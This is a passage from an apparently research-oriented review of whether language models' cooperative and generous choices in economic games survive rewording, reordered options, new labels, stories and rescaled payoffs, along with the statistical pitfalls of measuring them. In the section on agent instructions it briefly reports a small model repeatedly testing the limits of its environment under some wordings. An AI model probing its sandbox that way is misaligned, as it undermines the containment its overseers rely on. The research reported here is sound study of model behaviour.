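Even a million replies to one wording would leave an error of 20 points. The researcher wouldn't notice, because the usual calculation for 100 replies to one prompt gives a standard error of at most 5 points. Messing found the same problem in comparisons of chatbot answers. With one prompt and one AI judge, intervals that should have contained the average across all prompts and judges 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 comparisons. The extra comparisons had narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to that average.

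Whether a battery needs varied wordings depends on the claim it is meant to support. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of questions they come from. Running the same ten prompts repeatedly is enough for a claim about those prompts, but a claim that a model is generous however the game is worded needs a varied sample of wordings.

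The last row of the table has the smallest error, but it would make a poor invariance test. With one reply per wording, a model that cooperates half the time under every wording looks the same as one that always cooperates under half the wordings and never under the rest. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that single replies can make sampling noise look like an effect of the prompt. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched in only 70.5% of valid pairs, so a paraphrase that changes 30% of such answers may have had no effect.

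### Sampling or reading the probabilities

Researchers can sometimes avoid sampling noise by reading the probability a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the answer must be J or K, a single call gives both probabilities. This could reveal a shift in the probability of J from 52% to 48%, which would take thousands of sampled replies to establish.

Reading answer probabilities directly works best when the model gives a single-token answer straight away. An amount such as $50 may take several tokens, and a model can write it as a numeral or in words, so the researcher has to add up the probabilities of the alternatives. Some probability may also go to a refusal or an opening remark. If the model reasons first, the probability of J depends on the reasoning it has just written, so the researcher still has to sample many chains of reasoning. Many commercial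 services don't provide the probabilities. For free-text answers and reasoning models, repeated sampling is usually the practical choice.

Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero is no substitute. The model then picks the most probable token at every step, which Messing points out hides how uncertain the choice was. A fall in the probability of cooperating from 95% to 55% would change no answers, even though a fall from 51% to 49% would reverse them all.

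### From replies to choices

Free-text replies need a parser, which is a program or second model that extracts the choice. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for this, with the same extraction instructions for every story. They checked 280 results by hand and found no errors. The parser failed to find an answer in about 0.01% of 1.9 million replies, and in 0.8% for the worst combination of model, game and story. Such rare failures could hardly explain differences between stories. Einwiller and colleagues instead had each model interpret its own replies, so a difference between two models in that study could partly reflect how they interpreted the replies.

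Missing answers cause bias when some wordings produce more of them than others. Suppose a model shares the money in 60 of 100 replies and keeps it in 40. Under a second wording it still shares in 60 but refuses to answer in 20 of the cases where it would have kept the money. If the researcher drops the refusals, the sharing rate rises from 60% to 75%, although the model shares no more often than before. Einwiller and colleagues dropped refusals and invalid answers. Li and colleagues kept undecided replies in the total and, where there were many, also reported how often the model made a decision. A researcher can also calculate the rate twice, counting all the refusals first as keeping and then as sharing. In the example, this gives a range of 60% to 80%.

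A formatting error can distort the results even more. In Messing's analysis of a multiple-choice test, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it hit the length limit before giving an answer. With that prompt excluded, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

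The analysis should show the choices under each variant and, for comparison, how much replies vary when the same prompt is repeated. Ten wordings make 45 pairs, so if researchers test every pair at the usual 5% level, about two will appear to differ by chance. Huynh and colleagues used a stricter threshold to allow for their 35 comparisons. Closely related prompts should not count as independent evidence. The 285 ProtectionBench prompts come from only 34 scenarios, and many of the prompts differ only in the breed of dog or the age of the person, so Li and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenarios.

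## Do prosocial choices survive paraphrase, reordered options and new labels?

Some models make nearly the same prosocial choices however researchers phrase the question. Others change their answers when researchers alter a single sentence, the order of the options or the name of an action. A model can also be consistent in one game but not in another.

### Ten wordings of a dictator game

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Mini split the money erratically in Einwiller and colleagues' ten-dollar dictator game, and Mixtral 8x7B did so to a lesser extent. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split. Most uneven splits favoured the other player, and Gemini, Grok and Llama 3 70B often gave away more than half, but Qwen 2.5 7B was more selfish than the other models.

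Gemini was far more generous when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so almost only the wording changed. Some of the other units, such as litres of water and kilograms of rice, also changed what the players were dividing.

System prompts also had an effect. Short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, except to Mixtral. Longer ones, modelled on those that AI companies use in their products, sometimes had large effects. Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini became more generous under DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts, while Claude's prompt changed little for any model. The results for Llama are unclear, because Einwiller and colleagues list it among the models that became more generous but later write that it did not change significantly. A long system prompt can describe what kind of assistant the model is and how it should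 behave, so swapping one for another changes the meaning as well as the wording.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of paraphrase. Its plots pool the ten wordings with the ten repeats of each, so a wide spread could come from the wording or from random variation between repeats. Each model also judged its own answers. If Gemini sometimes mistook the amount it kept for the amount it gave, a split of $7 to $3 in its own favour would appear generous, and some wordings might cause that mistake more often than others. Einwiller and colleagues considered using several judges but left them out to keep the first version of their method simple.

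### Four ways to present a pre-filled answer

Forms and apps often fill in a default value that the user can change. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts tested whether such defaults change models' choices in two social dilemmas in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (2026). They ran seven models with reasoning switched off and read the probability of each answer directly.

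In the first game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. As the total taken increases, the group's reward rises and then falls, and each player's share is proportional to what they took. The group does best if everyone takes about 11.5 tokens, but self-interested players would each take about 18. In the second game, four players hold 50 units each and choose how much to contribute to a public account, keeping the rest in a private account. If contributions reach 60 in total, everyone keeps their full private account; otherwise everyone loses 90% of it.

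The default appeared as a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured its effect as net pull:

net pull = P(d when d is pre-filled) − P(d when nothing is pre-filled)

Here P(d) is the probability that the model chooses the value d. If a model picks 26 with probability 0.05 when there is no default and 0.65 when 26 is pre-filled, the net pull is 0.60. A net pull of zero means the default did not change how often the model chose that number, and a negative net pull means the default made the model choose it less often. The table gives the average net pull across models and default values.

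| Sentence after the pre-filled value | Shared resource | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

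Individual models swing much more than the averages do. The next table shows how often five of the models chose 26 in the shared-resource game when 26 was the default. These are raw probabilities, but the no-default probability is the same across each row, so the difference between two columns is also the difference in net pull.

| Model | Pre-selected | Pre-filled | Shown by default | System suggests |
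|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the default was 26, Qwen3.5-9B never chose it under one wording and nearly always chose it under two others. Llama never followed a default of 26, but it chose a default of 18 with probability 0.99 or higher under three wordings and never under "shown by default". Following a default of 26 is hard to justify by payoffs, because under the game's formula four players who each took 26 would lose about 31 units in total, while taking 11.5 each would gain them about 53.

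"The system suggests" presents the number as a recommendation from a source. A player who doesn't know what the others will do might reasonably take that as a hint that the number is sensible or that the other players see the same suggestion. In McKenzie and colleagues' terms, the sentence is not information equivalent to a plain pre-filled number, so a shift under this wording alone would not show that a model lacks a stable preference.

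But the instability doesn't depend on that sentence. The "pre-selected" and "pre-filled" versions both tell the player that a number is already there and that another is allowed, and neither names a recommender. Yet GPT-5.4 chose 26 about a quarter of the time with "pre-selected" and nearly nine times in ten with "pre-filled". Deference to recommendations can't explain this pattern, because the model followed the explicit suggestion only 38% of the time. Repeating the number, as the "pre-filled" sentence does, probably doesn't explain it either, because the "shown by default" sentence also repeats the number and had the weakest effect on average.

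Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the strength of a default's pull depends more on wording than on the model. Their results are less clear-cut, since GPT-5.1 followed the default of 26 under every sentence and Llama followed it under none. The pull also depends on the game. Under the "pre-selected" sentence, GPT-5.4's average net pull was 0.63 in the shared-resource game and 0.04 in the public-account game, while Llama's was 0.35 in the first and 0.97 in the second.

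People follow defaults too. In an earlier experiment with the shared-resource game, a default of 23 raised people's average first-round extraction by 5.4 tokens, from 14.4 to 19.8. The same default raised the models' average by 3.3 tokens. The large swings in models' choices between near-synonymous sentences are a bigger problem for measuring their preferences, and the human comparison does not cover them.

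### The order of the options

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested option order in 180 coordination scenarios, in which two copies of a model do well only if both pick the same option. With a fixed order, the copies matched 85% of the time. Randomising the order lowered the match rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This shows that order affects play, but it reveals little about social preferences, because picking the first option is a reasonable way to coordinate with somebody who sees the same list.

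The Social Value Orientation task is a more direct test. Participants choose between ways of dividing a resource with another person, and their choices show how much weight they give to that person's payoff. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the task to eight models and found that reversing the options tended to make the models look less prosocial. The scores also depended on whether the prompt asked the model to choose as a participant or to predict what a participant would choose, but that changes the model's role as well as the wording.

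The same eight models were steadier in a centipede game, where two players take turns and a shared pot grows each time one of them passes. Whoever takes ends the game with 75% of the pot and leaves the other player 25%. Saponara and colleagues found that the models' play hardly changed with minor changes to the prompt. But most models also played the same way whether a pass at the last turn left both players with nothing or split the pot evenly. A purely selfish player would do that too, because taking earns more at the last turn in both versions, and so would a model that had not understood the payoffs. Three of the eight models passed a comprehension test less than 23% of the time. GPT-5.1 clearly responded to the ending, passing at every turn when the game ended in an even split but starting to take in the second half when it ended in nothing.

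### How averaging can hide a bias

Many studies deal with order and label effects by randomising the order and labels of the options. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, for example, draws one of six pairs of neutral letters for each trial and shuffles the options in every round. As with counterbalancing, the average then does not show whether a model prefers one letter or position.

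Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call the extreme case "position lock", where a model gives the same answer letter whatever the options are. Suppose two models each play four trials of a dictator game in which they can share the money or keep it, with "share" listed first in two trials and second in the other two. One model always picks the first option, and the other has no settled preference.

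| Trial | Listed first | Locked model | Undecided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share | Share | Share |
| 2 | Share | Share | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Keep | Share |
| 4 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Both models share in two of four trials, a sharing rate of 50%. The researcher can distinguish them by calculating the rate separately for each order. The locked model shares 100% of the time when "share" comes first and 0% when it comes second, a gap of 100 percentage points. The undecided model shares half the time in each order, so its gap is zero.

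Four trials are too few, because a model answering at random would pick the first option all four times in one set out of sixteen. With 50 replies in each order, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the two sharing rates. The gap also shows partial biases. A model that shares 90% of the time when "share" comes first and 50% when it comes second averages 70%, but at least two in five of its answers depend on the order.

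Won and colleagues found position lock in dilemmas about values, such as workplace trade-offs, rather than in economic games. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 replies under each order, so it looks perfectly balanced between the two sides when the orders are averaged. Across 18 dilemmas, they checked whether each model's most common letter was the same in both orders. It was the same in all 18 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 11 for Opus and in 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. A model with no preference would produce about 6 matches by chance, so Sonnet's 9 matches are not clear evidence of a lock.

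The lock made Opus look more neutral than it was. In the seven dilemmas where its answers followed the content, it favoured one side by about 81 to 19 on average, compared with about 67 to 33 across all 18. When the researchers connected to Opus directly and let it reason, the number of locked dilemmas fell from 11 to 4.

### New names for the actions

If option A always comes first, researchers can't tell whether a model prefers the letter A or the first position. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) separates the two by listing B before A in repeated games. The extra probability stayed on A, so the bias was toward the letter. Stating in the prompt what the model believed about its opponent removed much of this bias.

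*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses four games, and in each one the cooperative action is labelled A and listed first. A model that simply favoured the letter A would therefore look cooperative in every game. The paper acknowledges that its main experiment was not repeated with the labels swapped or the order reversed.

The largest label effect in a social dilemma comes from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four models play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, and removed the game's familiar features one at a time. They dropped a hint about the game's equilibrium, then dropped its name, then rescaled the payoffs without changing its structure, and finally replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table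 shows how often the first player cooperated in the original game, just before the labels changed, and after they changed.

| Model | Original game | No name or hint, payoffs rescaled | Circle and Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 89% | 47% |

For the three larger models, most of the change came with the new labels. The exact rates under "Circle" and "Square" are uncertain because each model had only three to five sampled runs, and these varied widely, but the direction was the same for all four models. The rest of the presentation can also matter a lot. Llama 3 8B went from almost always defecting to always cooperating before the labels changed.

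Removing the word "Cooperate" changes the prompt's meaning, because the word describes what the action does and suggests that it is the decent thing to do. The result therefore doesn't show that the models are sensitive to arbitrary labels. Swapping "Circle" and "Square" would be a surface change, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos don't report cooperation separately for the two assignments.

Neutral labels do not reveal a single underlying cooperation rate either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and randomly assigned the two shapes to the actions. Six of these games were social dilemmas. Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in at most 1% of rounds in each of the six, compared with 47% in the disguised prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs differed, so some of that gap could be a reasonable response to the incentives. Even so, the 47% describes Qwen's play in one game and is not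 a general measure of how cooperative the model is.

### Rewording instructions to agents

All the tests so far ask for short answers. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) reworded the instructions for longer tasks, in which a model works as an agent in a folder of files for up to 50 turns. The folders held records from public services, such as a city's budgeting round or a hospital's ward planning, and the instructions left the agent to decide what to do. The results show which parts of a model's behaviour survive rewording, but they do not measure social preferences because nobody divides money in these tasks.

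The rewording pilots used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Kozachek and Srivastava wrote two new versions each of "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." They ran each new version ten times per model in each of four scenarios, for 320 runs. The kind of file each model wrote stayed the same throughout. Llama's files contained only generic filler. Qwen wrote files less often, but they agreed with the records.

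The frequency of each behavior was much less stable. Llama produced a file or set itself a task in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and scenario. In the education scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original "Do what you want." prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under the other. In an earlier pilot of 80 runs in a nearly empty folder, one model made about three attempts per run to test the limits of its environment under some wordings and almost none under others.

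Some of these changes may have nothing to do with wording. In the city budgeting scenario, Llama's production rate was 53% under the original "Do what you want." prompt and between 80% and 100% under the two rewordings. When Kozachek and Srivastava reran the original prompt with the same random seeds, the rate was 100%, so repeating the prompt unchanged moved the result at least as far as either rewording did. Qwen's swing from never asking for an instruction to always asking is too large to be ordinary sampling noise, but they did not repeat the original prompt in the education scenario, so it is hard to know how much of the swing the wording caused.

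## Do choices survive a new story or morally loaded words?

Models' choices often change when the story or the moral wording changes. Models cooperate more in stories about allies than in stories about enemies, and two descriptions of the same vote can produce nearly opposite results. But a new story or a moral word usually changes the meaning of the situation, so a different choice may be a reasonable response to something the payoffs leave out.

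### Prisoner's dilemmas turned into stories

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write short stories based on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The stories covered ten topics, from fifth-century politics to sport. They took place in the real world or an imaginary one, and the players were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. The model wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations. In one story, the head of the International Monetary Fund decides whether to lend to developing countries on strict or flexible terms while the head of the World Bank faces the same choice.

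GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama itself then chose between options A and B. Each model received every story twice, once with cooperation as option A and once as option B. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Relationship | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 72% | 65% | 54% |
| Neutral | 61% | 53% | 49% |
| Enemies | 44% | about 47% | 40% |

Claude's rate with enemies is an estimate based on its overall average and its other two rates. The relationship affected GPT-4o more than the topic did, and the opposite was true for the other two models. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about twenty-first-century world politics but only 26% of those about sport.

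GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time on average in both real-world and imaginary settings, but its rates differed greatly between the two within some kinds of story. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. Claude and Llama showed similar drops. Robinson and Burden do not identify the cause. The two sets of stories share a topic and a relationship, but they differ in everything else the story generator invented, including what each option involves.

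Robinson and Burden told Llama, which generated the stories, not to print the payoffs, because they wanted models to respond to the situation rather than to a familiar puzzle. Whether two stories describe the same game therefore depends on how accurately Llama turned the numbers into prose, and some of the published examples don't match the payoffs. In one, a Roman emperor and a Persian king each choose between building an army and investing in the economy. Both empires get "moderate growth" if both arm and also if both invest, so mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection. In another, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden each decide whether to endorse a candidate in a US election. The story omits what New Zealand's leader gains by staying neutral while her ally endorses a candidate. If she gains nothing extra, her best reply is to endorse too, and the game is not a prisoner's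 dilemma.

"Cooperation" can mean very different things in stories with the same payoffs. In a story about a tennis match, it means that Rafael Nadal plays defensively, so a model's choice to attack is weak evidence of how much weight it gives to an opponent's payoff.

Adding numerical payoffs to a story may also affect choices. Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and on chicken, a game in which the worst outcome occurs when neither player gives way. Across 14 models, the choices that game theory predicts for self-interested players became 7.7 percentage points more common, and choices that maximise the total payoff became 10.6 points less common. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, models defected 91% of the time on average. The shift could occur because the numbers make the consequences clearer or because they make a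 story look more like a textbook exercise.

### A common enemy or a rival seller

*Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) used the same payoffs in every version of its prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played ten rounds, and in each round the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. Each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 8 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 cents and the cooperator nothing.

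The neutral version described the player only as "together with" another participant. In the enemy version, the players deterred a common enemy by cooperating, and in the competition version they were rival sellers. For each model, 200 pairs played each version. The last column of the table comes from an earlier experiment with people, which had only one round.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
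|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Common enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

The competition version lowered cooperation in all three groups, and the drop was larger for GPT-4 than for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's cooperation in that version was already between 50% and 70% in the first round, so retaliation in later rounds can't explain the whole drop.

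A model could have a good reason to defect in the competition version. In the prompt, if both sellers cooperate, "you successfully exploit customers" and share the monopoly profit. The customers are outsiders, and the payoffs do not include their losses, so a model that defects may be responding to their interests.

Engel and colleagues' other versions fit this explanation for GPT-4. Their regression coefficients imply that it cooperated about 37% of the time in a second story about price-fixing, but about 99% of the time in a war story, where cooperating meant that two armed countries left each other in peace. GPT-4 was therefore not simply reacting to conflict. GPT-3.5 doesn't show the same pattern, since it cooperated about 44% of the time in the second price-fixing story and 55% in the war story. In the neutral and enemy versions, the final question was also how many cents the player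 would give to the other, while in the competition version it was which option the player chose. Some of the drop may come from losing the word "give".

Engel and colleagues then had GPT-4 move first against 304 people in a Cologne laboratory. The competition version had lowered GPT-4's cooperation by 58 points compared with the neutral version when its partner was another copy of GPT-4. With human partners, its cooperation in the two versions differed by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The enemy version had lowered cooperation by 24 points between copies, but it raised GPT-4's cooperation with human partners by 16 points. The people's choices did not differ significantly between versions.

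Some of this reversal probably came from how the people played. GPT-4 reacted strongly when a human partner defected, and 41% of people defected in the first round of the neutral version, compared with 32% in the enemy version. Even so, researchers can't assume that a framing effect measured between two copies of a model will also appear when the model deals with a person.

### A public goods game as a community project

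In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked whether their results held up under a new story. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round. Players chose between two groups, and members of one could pay to reward or punish each other. In the new story, the players were "community members" who made "investments" in a shared project, and the groups were called "Independent" and "Accountable".

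In the story, Llama 3.3 70B still contributed much more than the reasoning model o1-mini, the other model in the check. Llama contributed 93.5% of its tokens in the original version and 94.0% in the story. But the share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding, meaning a contribution of five tokens or fewer, fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour depends more on their strategic calculations than on the phrasing. For o1-mini, the evidence is weak. They ran the story version once per model, compared with five runs of the original. The seven players also saw each other's past contributions, so the 105 contribution decisions in a run are not independent. In its one story run, o1-mini free-rode less often than in any of the six runs with changed payoffs or endowments instead.

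The story also added some encouragement to cooperate. It told players that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, and asked them to think about what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". The fall in free-riding could have come from these additions, the new setting or chance.

### Exploitation, risk and hunger

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested moral vocabulary more directly. Two copies of a model played two versions of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, 30 times each. The standard version named the game and called the actions "cooperate" and "defect". The moral version left out the game's name and asked players to choose between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain.

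GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 percentage points more often under the moral wording, and DeepSeek V3.2 cooperated 2.2 points more often. The changes for Claude Haiku 4.5 (up 0.8 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (down 9.0 points) were not statistically significant, but Gemini's estimated drop is too large to count as evidence that its choices were stable.

Both versions told the model to maximise its own total points, so neither gave it a moral reason to avoid exploiting its partner. The wording could still change its prediction of how a partner with the same instructions would play. If that is why GPT-5.2 cooperated more, the change served its assigned goal, because its average payoff rose by about 0.42 points per round. The Community Game may have affected people in a similar way.

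Ye and colleagues also wrote a version that left the game unchanged but described cooperating as "safer" and defecting as "riskier". These labels are misleading for a single round, where defecting is safer because a defector always earns at least one point while a cooperator can earn nothing. Compared with the standard wording, DeepSeek cooperated 6.7 percentage points less often and Haiku 3.3 percentage points more often. The other two models showed no significant change.

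*Words Matter* (Kořínek and Štekerová, 2026) reports the largest effect in a repeated game. Four models played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma under neutral, positive or hunger-themed instructions. Positive wording increased cooperation by 4 to 9 points, and the hunger theme increased it by up to 80. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 were highly sensitive to the wording, but Llama 3.2 barely responded. Hunger can change what the same payoff is worth. If payoffs stand for food, going from zero to one may matter far more than going from three to five.

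### Two descriptions of one vote

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a large framing effect without adding a relationship or a moral verb. They asked 82 models to vote for A or B, 20 times for each description. Anyone who votes A survives, but a person who votes B survives only if enough others also vote B.

The first description is written from the individual's point of view. If you choose A, you survive, and if you choose B and fewer than half of people choose B, you die. The second describes what happens to the group. If more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. The consequences are the same except in an exact tie, which the second description does not cover.

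The models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the first description and 68.8% under the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. For DeepSeek's models, the rate rose from 25% to 35%, which was not a significant change. The models chose neither option in 6% of replies under the first description and 10% under the second, too few to explain the gap.

Voting A is always safe, so a voter who cares only about their own survival has no reason to choose B. A voter who cares about others might choose B to help the other B voters reach a majority, but whether that is worth the risk depends on how many others are likely to choose B. The second description makes B sound like the way to save everyone, so a voter might expect more people to choose it. In McKenzie and colleagues' terms, the two descriptions are almost logically equivalent but not information equivalent.

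This could justify some change in the vote, but it relies on a weak hint. Both descriptions let the reader work out who survives under any result except a tie. A swing of 64.5 points suggests that many models relied heavily on which consequences the prompt spelled out.

### When is a changed choice reasonable?

The word "ally" suggests that the partner will probably cooperate. That expectation alone can change the choice of a player with fixed preferences, as in the earlier example with α = β = 0.6. "Ally" may also imply an obligation to help, just as "cheat" implies that an action breaks a rule.

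Like language-based preferences, this explanation can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers could predict what a word should lead a player to expect, then ask the model in a separate conversation how likely an ally is to cooperate.

Ye and colleagues suggest a way to classify changes before interpreting them. They call a factor context-relevant if human studies or established theory give it a meaningful role in the behaviour being simulated. A model's response to such a factor shows the conditions under which a finding holds, while a response to an irrelevant factor shows that the finding depends on how the researchers built the simulation. This is a sensible standard for simulating people, but it does not settle whether a response is reasonable, because people also follow arbitrary defaults and copying them does not make a model's choice a good one.

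GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with allies and 44% with enemies. Both rates may be sensible, but the difference limits what researchers can claim. The average of the two is not a general measure of GPT-4o's willingness to cooperate, because it depends on how many stories of each kind the researchers included.

### Comparisons that keep the information fixed

Robinson and Burden's swap of the option letters avoids most of these problems because it changes only the letter and position of the cooperative option, not the story, the relationship or the consequences. Claude and Llama changed their decision in 15% of cases and GPT-4o in 21%, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero. Cooperation usually fell when the cooperative option came second, a change that no expectation about allies or enemies can justify.

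The similarity experiments in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* kept the relationship fixed but replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the score, so that 80% similar became 20% different. Models tended to cooperate less when the prompt emphasised differences. Choosing to mention differences may hint at something, but the number leaves much less room for interpretation than a word like "enemy".

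Researchers can also vary a label separately from the expectation it carries. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, did this with self-recognition in seven models. When the partner's choices correlated with their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. The label "self" therefore seems to matter because of what it implies about the partner's choice. Researchers could test "ally" the same way by pairing it with different stated probabilities that the partner will cooperate. If the label still changes the model's choice when the probability is the same, expectations about the partner's move don't fully explain the effect.

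Moving second also makes those expectations irrelevant, as in the experiments by Ellingsen and colleagues. In Engel and colleagues' game, the cleanest test would be the second player's choice in the last round, because there are no later rounds to consider. But their published rates for pairs of models combine both players' choices, so they do not isolate this one.

Capraro and Vanzo's six dictator-game verbs would also work as a test for models, but "steal" would still suggest that the money belongs to someone else. Researchers cannot remove that meaning without removing the word, but they can vary the cost of being generous under each verb. The dictator in the earlier example should switch to keeping the money when generosity costs more than 60 cents under "steal" and more than 32 cents under "boost". If a model consistently switches at a different cost under each verb, the verb may have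 changed only how wrong keeping the money seems. That explanation fails if the model's choices under one verb have no regular relation to the cost.

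## Do choices survive translation or a change of payoff units?

Models often choose differently when researchers translate a game or multiply all its payoffs by the same number. A player who cares only about the payoffs should ignore both changes. But it is hard to change only the language or the units, because a translation can accidentally alter the rules and bigger numbers can imply higher stakes.

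### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Han and colleagues tested both translation and a change of payoff units on a large scale. They had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation. They told each copy to keep its total penalty as low as possible, and in every round it picked Option A or Option B. The table gives a copy's own penalty first and its partner's second.

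| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Player picks B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Option A always gives the player a smaller penalty than option B: 6 instead of 10 if the partner picks A, and 0 instead of 2 if the partner picks B. But both players do better if both pick B (2 each) than if both pick A (6 each), so picking B is cooperating and picking A is defecting.

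Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. With a multiplier of 10, penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 become 0, 20, 60 and 100. Option A still gives a player the smaller penalty whichever option the other player chooses, and both players are still better off if both choose B than if both choose A, because multiplying all the penalties by a positive number doesn't change which is smaller.

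The same is true for a player who cares about the partner. Suppose a player minds each point of the partner's penalty w times as much as a point of their own. If the partner picks B, the player's weighted penalty is 10w for picking A and 2 + 2w for picking B, so the player cooperates if w is above 1/4. Multiplying every penalty by λ changes these values to 10λw and 2λ + 2λw. The λ cancels, so the threshold is still 1/4. If the partner picks A, the threshold is 2/3 at every scale.

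Han and colleagues' prediction that rescaling has no effect assumes that the player cares only about the stated penalties and ignores how the numbers are written. A moral aversion that stays fixed while the penalties grow would break the first assumption. Suppose betraying a cooperative partner feels as bad to a player as 3 penalty points. In the original game, cooperating with that partner adds 2 points to the player's penalty, so the player cooperates. When the penalties are multiplied by 10, cooperating adds 20 points, so the player defects. A change in choices under rescaling is therefore evidence against a preference over payoffs alone, but the player may still have stable preferences of another kind.

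The experiment ran every combination of five models, ten multipliers, five languages and four persona pairings ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The next table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten multipliers, averaged over languages and personas.

| Model | Lowest rate (multiplier) | Highest rate (multiplier) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
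| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% (0.25) | 45.2% (1) | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% (100) | 49.4% (0.1) | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% (1,000) | 87.2% (0.25) | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% (0.01) | 68.0% (5) | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% (0.01) | 91.0% (2) | 0.636 |

The highest and lowest of ten measured rates will differ somewhat even if the multiplier has no effect. To allow for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the multipliers among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the range each time. About one shuffle in 400 produced a range as large as Claude's, and none produced a range as large as any other model's.

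The models responded differently to the multiplier. Qwen cooperated slightly less as the numbers grew, as a player with a fixed moral cost would. GPT and Grok cooperated far more at most larger multipliers than at the smallest, which a fixed moral cost can't explain. Grok's changes were also erratic. In English, it cooperated 14% of the time with a multiplier of 0.01, practically always with 10, 72% with 100, and practically always with 1,000. Averaging the five models hides much of this variation because their changes partly cancel. The average cooperation rate varies by only 15 percentage points across the multipliers, while the typical model's rate varies by 25.

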